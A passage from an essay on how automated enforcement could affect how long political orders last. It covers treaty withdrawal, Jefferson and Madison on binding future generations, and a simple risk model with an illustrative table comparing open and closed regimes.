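| Either government alone, after giving notice | Persuade or replace their own government | It ends once either government withdraws |

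Many treaties let members leave after giving notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An automated treaty with the same rule would stop secret cheating but not open withdrawal, so each country would still have to prepare for the other to leave.

If both governments must agree to end the ban, a dictator in one country could keep it in force against the wishes of voters in the other. Requiring a majority in each country avoids this but gives each population a veto. If the countries have equal populations, and 80 per cent of people in one and 40 per cent in the other want to end the ban, it continues even though 60 per cent of the combined population opposes it.

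A ban that nobody can end might start with popular consent and later lose it completely. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because by then most of the adults alive when it was made would be dead.

Applying Jefferson's rule to a ban on a deadly virus would be dangerous. An outbreak could kill people in countries that had never signed the treaty, as well as people too young to vote. There is a good case that the ban would be right even if most citizens of both countries came to oppose it. But the same machines could enforce a ban on a religion, which would be wrong from the start even if a large majority approved it in 2040.

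Whether a government lasts is therefore a separate question from whether it has a moral right to rule. A dictator with a designed population could rule for centuries without any right to do so, and an elected government with every right to rule can fall to a coup in one night. Automation could make either kind of government last.

### Does openness make an order last longer?

An order that people can revise may survive longer because it can correct its mistakes, as the United States has done by amending its constitution. Voters can remove a bad leader without destroying the system, and critics can point out failures that frightened officials would hide.

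Opponents can also exploit openness. Many of the rulers Guriev and Treisman describe were elected and then weakened the institutions that had let them win. Foreign propaganda can easily enter an open country, and persuasive AI doesn't require a large model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Madison had a different objection to Jefferson's plan. He thought a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age.

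Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the risks. Let m be the yearly risk that a serious mistake would bring down a closed order, c the share of such mistakes that an open order corrects in time, and k the yearly risk that opponents use its openness to take over. The open order's yearly risk is then (1 − c)m + k, so openness helps it survive if:

c × m > k

The table uses invented figures and assumes that an open order corrects 80 per cent of its serious mistakes.

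| Who or what enforces the order | Risk from mistakes (m) | Risk of takeover (k) | Closed order lasts 75 years | Open order lasts 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2% | 1% | 22% | 35% |
| Machines that suppress revolt | 0.5% | 1% | 69% | 44% |
| Machines that suppress revolt and protect elections | 0.5% | 0.1% | 69% | 86% |

If machines only suppress revolt, a closed order gains more from automation than an open one, because its ruler can survive mistakes that would once have led to his overthrow. If machines also prevent an elected leader from abolishing elections, the open order can become the more durable of the two.
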